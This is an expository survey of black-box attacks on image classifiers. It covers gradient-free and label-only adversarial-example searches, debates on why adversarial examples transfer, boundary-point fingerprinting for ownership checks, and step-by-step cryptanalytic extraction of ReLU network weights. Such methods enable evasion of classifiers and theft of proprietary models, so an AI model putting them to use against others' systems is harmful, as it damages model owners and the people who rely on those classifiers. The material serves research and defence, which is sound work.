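Choosing queries helped less as the programs became more complex, but it helped more on the harder equations. All the boxes were small and free of noise, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so these scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do. The grading method is also limited, because a grader who compares descriptions may mark down a rule that is worded differently from the true one but gives the same output on every input. Running both rules on the same inputs and comparing their outputs would avoid this problem, although it could miss differences on untested inputs.

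## Adversarial examples as measurements of a decision boundary

Copies of a classifier that agree with it on ordinary photographs can disagree with it on altered ones because their decision boundaries differ. A linear classifier's boundary is flat, but a neural network's can bend, and for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels it lies in a space with 150,528 dimensions. Nobody could map all of it, but an investigator can start from one image and estimate how far away the boundary is and which way it faces near that image.

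An image just across the boundary is an adversarial example if a person would still give it the old label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered such examples in deep networks. They took photographs that the image classifier AlexNet labelled correctly and made changes that people could hardly see, after which AlexNet labelled them "ostrich". On average, the changes amounted to less than two of the 255 steps of brightness. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces that label:

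$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+r) = l \ \text{ and } \ x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

The length of $r$ is the distance from the image to the nearest point with the label $l$. Even with white-box access, the search could only approximate the minimum, so the true distance may be shorter than the one it found.

Random changes rarely have this effect. On handwritten digits, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel made a network misread every digit. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, but the network still read about half of them correctly.

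*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes neural networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples mainly to their largely linear behaviour. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 150,528 inputs, with each weight either 0.001 or −0.001. Raising every input with a positive weight by one brightness step (1/255) and lowering the others by the same amount raises the score by about 0.59. If the direction of each change is random instead, most of the changes cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.0015. The ratio between the two is about 388, the square root of the number of inputs.

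### Substitutes and scores

An investigator without the weights can use white-box methods on a surrogate (a "substitute" in the paper's terms), as Nicolas Papernot and colleagues did in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). They used the surrogate to choose further inputs to send to the target. In one experiment, a surrogate trained this way gave the same label as the target on 78% of inputs, and a better rule for choosing which inputs to send raised agreement to 89%. They also tested models hosted by Amazon and Google, using 800 queries to train each surrogate. The Amazon model misclassified 96% of the adversarial examples made with its surrogate, and the Google model misclassified 89%.

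This method measures the substitute's decision boundary. The result applies to the black box only if the two boundaries are close together near the image, which the investigator can check by sending the adversarial example to the black box.

If the box returns probabilities, an investigator can estimate its gradient without a substitute, as Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues (2017) did in *ZOO*. They used finite differences, which means changing one input number slightly in both directions and comparing the scores:

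$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $h$ is a small number and $e_i$ changes only input $i$. The earlier logistic regression, with weights 2 and 1 and a bias of −2, returns 0.1213 for (0.01, 0) and 0.1171 for (−0.01, 0), so the probability rises at a rate of 0.21 as the first input grows. The same calculation for the second input gives 0.105. These rates are in the ratio 2 to 1, so the probability rises fastest in the direction (2, 1), which in a linear model is also the shortest way to the boundary.

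Estimating one complete gradient for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image would take 301,056 queries. *ZOO* therefore searches a simplified version of the image and concentrates on the inputs that seem to matter most. Rounding the outputs harms gradient estimation more than it harms solving for the parameters. With only two decimal places, the logistic regression would return 0.12 for all four queries, and the estimated gradient would be zero.

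### Working from labels alone

With hard-label access, comparing neighbouring inputs is informative only at the boundary, so the investigator has to find the boundary first. Bisection, which is also used to copy linear classifiers from labels, does this by repeatedly halving a segment whose endpoints have different labels. If the logistic regression returns only labels, it outputs "no" at (0, 0) and "yes" at (1, 1), and bisecting the segment between them converges on (0.667, 0.667). On a segment of length 1, 20 queries narrow the boundary's location to an interval of length $1/2^{20}$, slightly less than one millionth.

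With two inputs, a second boundary point nearby is enough to show which way the boundary faces. The investigator would need 150,528 boundary points for a model with 150,528 inputs, or about three million queries at 20 per point.

Averaging estimates the direction at right angles to the boundary with far fewer queries. The investigator takes small steps from the boundary point in many directions, reverses each step that gives a "no", and averages them all. From (0.667, 0.667), steps right, left, up and down give "yes", "no", "yes" and "no", so the average points 45° above the horizontal. Adding four diagonal steps changes the angle to 22.5°. The correct angle is 26.6°.

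Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* and described it as the first effective label-only method for large image classifiers. The attack starts from an image with a different label, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original photograph. Each step goes sideways in a random direction and then slightly towards the photograph. If the original label comes back, the program undoes the step. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways steps keep the different label. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too much for steps of that length, and the program shortens them.

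The Boundary Attack took an average of 1.2 million queries per image on the classifier ResNet-50. DeepFool, a white-box method, needed 7 predictions and 37 gradient calculations. The Boundary Attack's images were almost as close to the original photographs as DeepFool's, with a median distance about 15% greater.

The Boundary Attack learns little from the steps it undoes. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used both outcomes. Their program bisects to reach the boundary, averages random directions there to estimate the gradient's direction, moves that way, and bisects back towards the original image. The basic estimate is

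$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b,$$

where the $u_b$ are $B$ random directions, $\delta$ is the length of the step, and $\phi$ is 1 if the new label differs from the original one and −1 if it doesn't. The program begins with 100 directions and uses more in later rounds. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently smooth boundary, the expected direction approaches the true one as the steps get shorter.

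They compared the methods on 100 photographs with a ResNet-50. This table converts their median distances into the typical change per colour value, in steps of brightness out of 255:

| Method | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 24 | 21 | 1.8 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 6.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

After 10,000 to 15,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack did about as well as a leading white-box method, but its task was easier. It could produce any wrong label, while the white-box method had to produce a particular one. When HopSkipJumpAttack also had to produce a particular label, its median distance after 20,000 queries was 13 times as large.

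Labels can also correct a misleading white-box measurement. Defensive distillation trains a network on another network's softened probabilities, which makes the new network's probabilities in normal use almost exactly 0 or 1. Its gradients nearly vanish, and the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from almost 100% to 0.5%. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on two such networks and showed that the training had mostly hidden the gradients those attacks follow. The boundary was only about 8% further away than in an ordinary network on handwritten digits, and about 50% further on small colour photographs.

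Researchers are still trying to reduce the number of queries. Many recent methods use ray search, which measures the distance to the boundary along one direction from the original image and then adjusts the direction to shorten it. In the two-input example, the boundary is 2 away from (0, 0) going straight up, 1 going right, and 0.94 along the diagonal. The shortest distance is 0.89, in the direction (2, 1).

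*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) and *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) combine ray search with surrogate models. A surrogate's gradient provides a candidate direction, and the black box's labels show whether the boundary is closer that way. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) addresses the efficiency of label-only search, and *GuidedRay* (2026) addresses how to choose directions when the attacker wants a particular wrong label.

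### Why the same example fools different models

Substitutes are useful because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that those made for one model also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by training two networks of the same design on separate halves of a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Examples made for one network fooled it every time and fooled the other 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. With changes of 0.1 per pixel instead of about 0.06, the rate on the other network rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

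Adversarial examples also transfer between different kinds of model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regressions could each serve as surrogates for every technique tested except decision trees. The techniques they could stand in for included nearest neighbours, which labels an input by looking up the most similar training examples. Successful transfer is therefore poor evidence that a surrogate works the same way as the black box.

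Goodfellow and colleagues thought that linearity also explained transfer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes transfer to the data instead. It proposes that models learn patterns that people can't see but that help predict the labels of ordinary images. In this account, different models trained on similar data learn similar patterns, so a change that disturbs one model disturbs the others.

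They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if $y f(x)$ is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive when an opponent makes the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

Suppose a feature is 0.02 for every cat and −0.02 for every dog. It predicts the label perfectly, but if an invisible change can shift it by 0.05, an opponent can reverse its sign on any image. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature non-robust.

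To test whether non-robust features are enough to learn from, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, and then they recorded that label as correct. To a person, the result looks like a collection of mislabelled photographs. They trained a new network on it and tested the network on unaltered photographs with the true labels. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs:

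| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same new label for all images of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most informative. Suppose all the dogs are labelled "frog" in training. A network that learned what dogs look like would then call a real dog a frog. A network can recognise real dogs only if it learned from the invisible changes that had made images of some other class count as "dog".

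Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on images altered for a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images. This would be expected if transfer comes from shared features, although five designs are a small sample.

Replies followed in the online journal *Distill* in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether faint traces of robust features had leaked into the altered images. He trained a simple linear model on ten robust features alone. With the random labels, it reached 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so robust features could account for a good part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares his result with 88%, but that matches the figure for Restricted ImageNet.) With the fixed labels, it reached only 6.8%, worse than guessing, so he found no such leakage that would explain the 43.7%.

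Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples specific to one model by searching for changes that fooled a target network but not ten others trained on the same task. These examples fooled the target 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary adversarial examples fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the experiment with fixed labels using these examples, the resulting network learned nothing useful from the changes and classified 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on ordinary adversarial examples.

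In a third reply, Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was in effect distilling the old one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this fits their view, since the new network could pick up useful features from the old one only if the adversarial changes contained them. They also accepted Nakkiran's examples and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that because his examples don't transfer, they strengthen the link between transfer and features.

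The two sets of results are compatible, since each team used a different method to find its examples. Researchers still disagree about how real the invisible features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) describes later research in which the features worked in ordinary supervised training but did poorly in self-supervised learning, where the training data have no labels, and when a network trained on one task was reused for another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers another explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap.

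The features may also not be entirely invisible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed, from a choice of labels, what a computer would call an adversarial image. For most of the images, they did well above chance.

### Boundary points as fingerprints

An adversarial example that fools only one model can help to identify that model, while one that fools many reveals little about any of them. Suppose a company suspects that an online service is running a stolen copy of its classifier. The company can't confirm this with clear photographs, because any two good classifiers give them the same labels. Independently trained classifiers are more likely to disagree on images close to the decision boundary.

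*Adversarial Frontier Stitching for Remote Neural Network Watermarking* (2017) uses such points to watermark a model. The owner adjusts the boundary near some adversarial examples before releasing the model, and later checks how a suspect model labels them. The watermark carries no message, so the owner learns only whether it is present. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) instead uses a fingerprint, which is a list of points near the boundary and the labels the model gives them. Because this leaves the model unchanged, the owner can make a fingerprint even after the model has leaked.

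A stolen copy may no longer match the fingerprint perfectly, so the owner has to decide how many mismatches to allow. *FIT-Print* (2025) converts a suspect's answers into a string of bits, counts how many differ from the owner's string, and sets the limit so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. If an independent model matched each of $k$ bits by the toss of a coin, the chance that it would have at most $m$ mismatches is

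$$\frac{1}{2^k}\sum_{d=0}^{m}\binom{k}{d}.$$

The limit involves a trade-off. For a string of 20 bits, and a copy that still has a 95% chance of matching each bit, the calculated rates are:

| Mismatches allowed | False alarms | Copies detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02% | 92% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 99.97% |

Adversarial examples can transfer between models, so separately trained models can make the same mistakes rather than erring at random. Nakkiran wasn't testing fingerprints, but his experiment indicates how much this matters. If an owner used ordinary adversarial examples like his as fingerprints, an unmodified copy would give the expected wrong label 99.6% of the time, and an independently trained network of the same design would give it 52.1% of the time. With the examples he designed not to transfer, the rates would be 98.6% and 0.8%.

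These detection rates apply to an exact copy, but a thief is likely to change the model. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) lists possible changes, including further training, removing the less important weights, distillation into a new network, and training on adversarial examples. Each can move the boundary while leaving accuracy about the same, and a thief can combine them. A detection rate therefore means little without a description of how the copies were changed. *IrisFP* (2026) allows for some change by putting the points into groups. Each group has its own threshold for the share of answers that must match, and the owner claims a copy only if enough groups pass.

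Owners can cheat too, for example by choosing points that fool many independent models and then accusing their developers of theft. In *Ownership Verification of DNN Models Using White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a third party can choose the image and the conditions, and the owner must create an adversarial example that meets them. If the example has the same effect on the suspect model, the two models probably match. But a thief who has the weights could also pass this test, so the test can't show who trained the model.

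### From boundary points to the rule

Bisection assumes that the box always returns the same answer for the same input. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, a search of 20 queries has an 18% chance of at least one error, and an error near the start leaves the investigator searching the wrong half. They can repeat each query and take the majority answer, but this requires several times as many queries. If the segment crosses the boundary more than once, bisection finds only one of the crossings.

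The point a search finds may not be the nearest one. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on the same image, it settled on two different results at similar distances. An adversarial example therefore gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, and a failed search doesn't give a lower bound, because a better method might have found a closer point.

As with LIME's local formulas, even a perfect measurement at one point gives little information about the rest of the boundary. Suppose one box answers "yes" when two positive inputs add up to at least 2, and another answers "yes" when their product is at least 1. Both boundaries pass through (1, 1) and have the same direction there. But at (1.1, 0.9) the sum is 2 and the product is 0.99, so the first box answers "yes" and the second answers "no". An investigator who measured only the boundary's position and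 direction at (1, 1) couldn't tell whether the box adds or multiplies.

A complete map of the boundary would distinguish these two rules, but not two algorithms for the same rule. For example, a box that adds the logarithms of the inputs and outputs "yes" if the total is at least 0 always gives the same label as the box that multiplies.

Boundary points are much more informative if the investigator already knows what kind of model is being studied. In a ReLU network, the boundary consists of flat pieces, and it bends where a hidden unit switches on or off. The positions of the bends depend on the weights, and some methods of recovering the weights start by looking for the bends.

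## Recovering the weights of a neural network

If the black box returns numbers instead of labels, an investigator can find where a ReLU network's hidden units switch on or off without querying inputs near the decision boundary. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so a graph of its output against any one input is a straight line. When a unit switches, the slope changes abruptly, and each of these kinks is normally caused by a single unit.

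Suppose the box computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-3).$$

Someone who doesn't know the formula queries the function at 2 and 2.1 and gets 1 and 1.1, then queries it at 4 and 4.1 and gets 5 and 5.3. The line through the first pair of points is $x-1$, and the line through the second is $3x-7$. They cross at $x=3$, where both equal 2. A query at 3 also returns 2, so the kink is there. These five queries locate it exactly, whereas bisection would only narrow it down to an interval.

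The last query is needed in case there is more than one kink in between. Near $x=0$ the output is always 0, and that line crosses $3x-7$ at $x=7/3$, so with only one kink the box would return 0 there. It returns 4/3, so the investigator splits the interval and tries again.

At $x=3$ the slope rises from 1 to 3. The increase of 2 is the product of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights, which can't be separated from outside because of the scaling symmetry. The increase also doesn't show whether the unit is active to the left or right of the kink, since $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-3)$ and $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3-x)$ both raise the slope by 2. Each of the two units could be active on either side of its kink, and the four combinations give slopes of 0, −1, −2 and −3 to the left of both kinks. The observed slope there is 0, so both units are active to the right of their kinks. With $n$ units there would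 be $2^n$ combinations to check.

### Layer by layer

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) presents a procedure for recovering the weights of ReLU networks with any number of layers. It treats the weights as the secret key of a cipher and borrows from differential cryptanalysis, in which code-breakers compare a cipher's outputs for pairs of slightly different inputs.

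With several inputs, a unit in the first layer switches along a flat surface, which is a line if there are two inputs. Suppose the box computes $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 1)$ and the attacker has found a kink at (1, 1). To measure how much the slope changes there in a direction $\Delta$, they take a small step $\epsilon$ both ways:

$$\frac{f(x+\epsilon\Delta) + f(x-\epsilon\Delta) - 2f(x)}{\epsilon} = a\,|w\cdot\Delta|$$

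Here $w$ is the unit's vector of incoming weights and $a$ is its effect on the output. In a larger network, the other units behave linearly near the kink, so their contributions cancel. With a step of 0.1, the result is 6 along the first input and 3 along the second, so the first weight is twice the second in magnitude. Along both inputs at once, the result is 3 rather than the 9 that weights of the same sign would give, so the weights have opposite signs. The total must be zero at (1, 1), which gives the bias. The attacker now knows that the weights and bias are 2, −1 and −1, or a positive or negative multiple of these.

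The full procedure repeats four steps:

1. Search along random lines for kinks, until there are probably at least two for every unit.
2. Calculate the weights at each kink as if it belonged to the first layer. Kinks of the same first-layer unit give the same answer. Units in deeper layers give answers that rarely agree, because their switching surfaces bend, so the attacker discards any answer that doesn't recur.
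3. Work out the sign of each unit. A positive multiple of the weights makes no difference, but a negative one turns the unit on where it should be off.
4. Use the recovered layer to calculate what the next layer receives, and start again with that layer as the first.

The final layer has no ReLU, so the attacker can solve for its weights with ordinary linear equations.

Deeper layers cause two further problems. For a given input, about half of the units in a layer are off, and the weights that lead from them to the next layer don't affect the output. The attacker must therefore combine partial answers from several kinks of the same unit. Errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of one in a million in the first layer became one in ten thousand in the second, which could make the third layer impossible to recover. Carlini and colleagues therefore refine each layer before moving on. They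 use the partial copy to predict further kinks, and correct the weights where the real kinks are slightly elsewhere.

The attack recovers each unit's sign in one of two ways. If the layers narrow enough from input to output, the attacker can find one input that raises a single unit's total slightly above zero and another that lowers it slightly below. The output stays the same on the side where the unit is off, which reveals the sign. If a layer has more units than inputs, this generally isn't possible, and the attacker tries every combination of signs, about a million for a layer of 20 units and about $10^{77}$ for one of 256.

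To judge a copy $g$, Carlini and colleagues ask how often its output is within $\epsilon$ of the original's, and require

$$\Pr_{x}\left[\,|f(x)-g(x)| \le \epsilon\,\right] \ge 1-\delta.$$

With $\delta = 0$, $\epsilon$ is a limit on the error for every input in the tested range. The table gives this limit for four networks with one output each:

| Inputs | Units in each hidden layer | Weights | Queries | Largest output error |
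|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 128 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 784 | 32 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 80 | 40, 20 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 40 | 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

Recovering the first of these, a network trained to read handwritten digits, took less than an hour. An earlier method by Jagielski and colleagues used 1.2 million queries on a network of the same size, but the recovered network's output could be wrong by as much as 34.

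Carlini and colleagues calculated some of these limits by matching the recovered units with the original ones and comparing their weights. For a few networks, the matching failed even though the outputs agreed almost perfectly. The researchers suspected that two networks can be equivalent even when reordering and rescaling the units doesn't turn one into the other. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is equivalent to its shifted counterpart.

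The procedure depends on choosing the inputs. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1993 that deciding whether even a three-unit network can fit a fixed list of inputs and outputs is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known and most researchers think none exists. Their networks used an on-off function instead of ReLU. The result does not apply to an attacker who can choose inputs to search for kinks.

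### Finding the signs without trying every combination

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) removed the exhaustive search in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. Trying every combination takes exponential time, because each extra unit in a layer doubles the number of combinations. Their method runs in polynomial time, meaning that the time it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of units.

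Their main technique is the "neuron wiggle". At a kink, the attacker nudges the input in a direction that changes the target unit's total much more than those of the other units. The output probably moves more on the side of the kink where the unit is on, because the unit passes the change towards the output there but blocks it on the side where it is off.

A single test can mislead, because the attacker can't change one unit's output without changing others. Canales-Martínez and colleagues studied a network with 3,072 inputs and eight hidden layers of 256 units, trained on CIFAR-10. From the fourth layer on, small changes to the inputs could move a layer's outputs in only about 68 independent directions, so they repeated the test at 200 kinks for each unit and compared the results statistically. They also had faster methods, based on solving linear equations, for the first two hidden layers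 and the last one.

The network had about 1.25 million parameters. Across all eight layers, the wiggle initially got 10 of the 2,048 signs wrong. All ten were among the least certain tenth of the signs, which the program examines again after settling the others. Finding all the signs would take an estimated 32 minutes on a 256-core computer, whereas the older method would have had to try $2^{256}$ combinations per layer.

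The 32 minutes don't include recovering the weights themselves. Hanna Foerster and colleagues later combined both steps in one attack on networks with at most 100 hidden units in two layers. They found that recovering the signs took much less time than recovering the weights up to sign.

### Weights from labels alone

When Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov published their attack, they pointed out that returning only labels would defeat it. Labels alone don't show where the kinks are, because the answer stays "dog" on both sides of a kink unless the decision boundary is also there.

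Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, published the first attack that could in theory recover an equivalent network from labels. Each combination of units that are on and off gives the network a different linear formula. By studying the boundary near one point, the attacker can work out the formula there up to a constant. For a network with $n$ hidden units, $n+1$ well-chosen combinations contain all the information about the weights. The attacker can't see which units are on, though, and the amount of computation is on the order of

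$$n \cdot 2^{\,n^2+n+k}$$

for $k$ hidden layers. That is about 17 million steps for four units in two layers, and about $5 \times 10^{34}$ for ten. Chen and colleagues attacked yes-or-no classifiers with up to about 100,000 parameters in several hours on a single core. But these networks had at most four hidden units, so nearly all the parameters were weights on the inputs.

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) describe the number of queries in Chen and colleagues' attack as polynomial, but the limit that Chen and colleagues give doubles with every added unit.

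The method of Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues uses the bends in the decision boundary. The attacker bisects to find a point on the boundary, then walks along the boundary until it bends, which happens where it crosses the switching surface of some unit.

A single bend doesn't determine the unit's weights. Suppose one box outputs "yes" when $x_2 \ge \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)$ and another does so when $x_2 \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$. Both boundaries run along the horizontal axis as far as (1, 0) and then rise at 45°, so the boxes give the same label on every input. But the unit in the first box switches along the line $x_1 = 1$, and the unit in the second along $x_1 + x_2 = 1$. In a larger network, the boundary usually crosses the same switching surface in several places. With two inputs, two crossings determine the line. With three inputs, each bend is a crease, and two creases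 in different directions determine the plane that contains them. The same reasoning works with more inputs, and the attacker again has to work out which bends come from the same unit.

To find a unit's sign, the attacker moves the input away from a bend in two directions, one that raises the unit's total and one that lowers it. On the side where the unit is on, the change affects later layers more strongly, so the attacker tends to reach a bend caused by a later layer sooner. This doesn't always happen, so the program combines results from 100 to 1,000 bends.

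Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues report extracting a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden units in four layers and 935,370 parameters, but not every step of the experiment was black-box. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports that the program used to find the signs of trained networks calculated the direction of the decision boundary from the weights and detected when units switched by reading the network's internal state. A later version of Carlini and colleagues' paper added a fully black-box demonstration, but on a network whose weights the researchers had constructed rather than trained.

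The overall scale of the logits remains unknown, as with a linear classifier copied from labels, so a copy that matches every label can still give the wrong probabilities.

### Units that almost never switch

Every method so far depends on observing a unit switch between off and on. A unit that is off for every input contributes nothing and doesn't matter, but one that is always on contributes linearly, so it affects the output without causing kinks or bends.

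Canales-Martínez and colleagues argued that an always-on unit would do little harm, because the next layer's weights would absorb its linear behaviour. They found no such units in their trained network. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues also considered them rare. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, disagreed. In networks trained to high accuracy, they found units that kept the same state through a very large number of queries, and the number of queries needed to make some units switch grew exponentially with depth. If the share of inputs that turn a unit off fell tenfold with each layer, for example, an attacker would need about 100 million random queries to see a unit in the eighth layer switch off. An attacker could never observe a switch in a unit that no input turns off.

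One missing unit can stop the attack at the next layer. Suppose the second layer contains an ordinary unit with output $g$ and a unit that outputs $h+5$, where $h$ is the output of a unit in the first layer. Because $h$ is never negative, the second of these is always on. A unit in the third layer computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(2(h+5) - g - 14\big) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2h - g - 4).$$

An attacker who has missed the always-on unit $h$ tries to explain this third-layer unit using $g$ alone. The third-layer unit switches at $g = 2$ when $h$ is 3, and at $g = 6$ when $h$ is 5, so no single weight and bias fit both points. The attacker can't recover the third layer correctly, and the errors carry over to every layer after it.

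Ito and colleagues' remedy, cross-layer extraction, uses the switches of units in the next layer, which are easier to find. In the example, the attacker writes the third-layer unit in terms of both $g$ and $h$ and gets $\mathrm{ReLU}(2h-g-4)$. The copy then connects the first layer directly to the third and leaves out the always-on unit. This is in effect the absorption that Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected, but it requires connections that skip a layer.

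The 2024 attack therefore runs in polynomial time only if every unit that affects the output switches often enough for the attacker to notice. Cross-layer extraction avoids the exponential cost by producing a copy that matches the original as long as the apparently constant units keep their states, which they almost always do on random inputs. If a developer had built a backdoor that works by switching off one of these units, the copy wouldn't contain it, just as a learned state diagram can miss a combination lock.

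### Complete attacks in late 2026

At the Eurocrypt conference in 2026, other researchers demonstrated complete extraction of trained deep networks from raw outputs. In September, Ito and colleagues did the same from labels, using only black-box access at every step.

Their new way of finding signs requires no extra walking. At each bend, two flat pieces of the boundary meet, one where the unit is on and one where it is off. The program translates the unit's weights back into a direction in the input space and measures the angle between that direction and each piece. This angle varies more from bend to bend on the side where the unit is on. About 50 bends per unit are enough, and the attacker has usually collected them while recovering the weights. On a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 units, the method found 506 of 510 signs in layers two to five, not counting units that never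 switched.

Ito and colleagues ran the complete attack on much smaller networks, with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. The largest had 96 hidden units, compared with 832 in the partly white-box experiment. Every copy agreed with its original on more than 98% of 100,000 inputs. These inputs were random numbers, so the figure doesn't directly measure how closely the copies match the originals on the images the networks were built for.

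Nearly all of these attacks assume that the attacker knows how many layers the network has and how many units are in each. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) work out these numbers during the extraction, using raw outputs. They guess that a layer has one unit, then two, and so on, and run part of the attack with each guess. If the guess is too high, the weights recovered for the next layer end in zeros, one for each extra unit, so guessing eight units when there are five gives three zeros. They also check the guess with the sign test from the 2020 attack. With the right number of units, exactly one of the two nudged inputs leaves the output unchanged, and with too few, neither does. They stop at the last hidden layer, which they identify because it is the only one whose units have the same effect on the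 output at every kink.

*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes input from a small patch of the image, and units with different patches share the same set of weights, called a kernel. The weights an attacker recovers for a unit are zero outside its patch, so the non-zero weights show the size of the patch. Comparing several units shows how far apart the patches are.

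Many of these networks also use pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring outputs with their average or maximum. Max pooling creates another kind of kink, where two outputs in the group tie for the maximum. The weights recovered there are the difference between two shifted copies of the kernel, so they show which outputs belong to the same group. Kinks in raw outputs and bends in the decision boundary yield the same vectors, so the method works with either kind of access. Liu and colleagues report that they recovered the exact architecture of every network they tested, with few additional queries.

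Larger networks remain difficult to recover, even with access to their internals. In *Extraction meets Distillation* (October 2026), Biswas, Ojha and colleagues recovered as many weights as they could, then trained the rest of the copy on the original's labels. They call the result assisted extraction because their program could read gradients, the outputs of hidden units and the original's weights. The copies of two CIFAR-10 networks agreed with the originals on 56.40% and 58.29% of inputs, which was better than ordinary distillation in the same experiment but far from functional equivalence.

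On the two smallest artificial networks, agreement was between 98.9% and 99.9%. When Biswas and colleagues stopped the program from reading the original's weights while it looked for signs, it got more of them wrong, but the finished copy still agreed with the original on most inputs. High agreement is therefore poor evidence that an attack has recovered the weights.

### What the attacks assume

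The attacks on raw outputs assume that the box returns numbers with 64-bit precision, about 16 significant digits. An attacker has to take small steps to avoid crossing other kinks, and the resulting changes in output can be small enough for rounding to hide, as in gradient estimation.

Label-only attacks need precise inputs, though they don't need precise outputs. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, like the other researchers, assume the attacker can send any real numbers. An attacker could not locate a bend accurately through an image service that accepts only 256 levels of brightness.

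The attacks also require an activation function made of straight pieces. They can be adapted to variants such as leaky ReLU, which passes on a small fraction of a negative total instead of zero. A smooth function such as the sigmoid, used in logistic regression, has no kinks, so these attacks don't work on it. In 1994 Charles Fefferman proved that the complete outputs of a sigmoid network determine its architecture and weights up to symmetry, but his proof assumes that infinitely many outputs are known and gives no practical procedure for finding the weights.

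Finally, the box has to give the same answer whenever it receives the same input. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov suggested defending against the attack by adding random noise to the calculation and detecting suspicious queries. An attacker can average out the noise by repeating queries, but would need a very large number of repetitions to measure tiny differences in slope.

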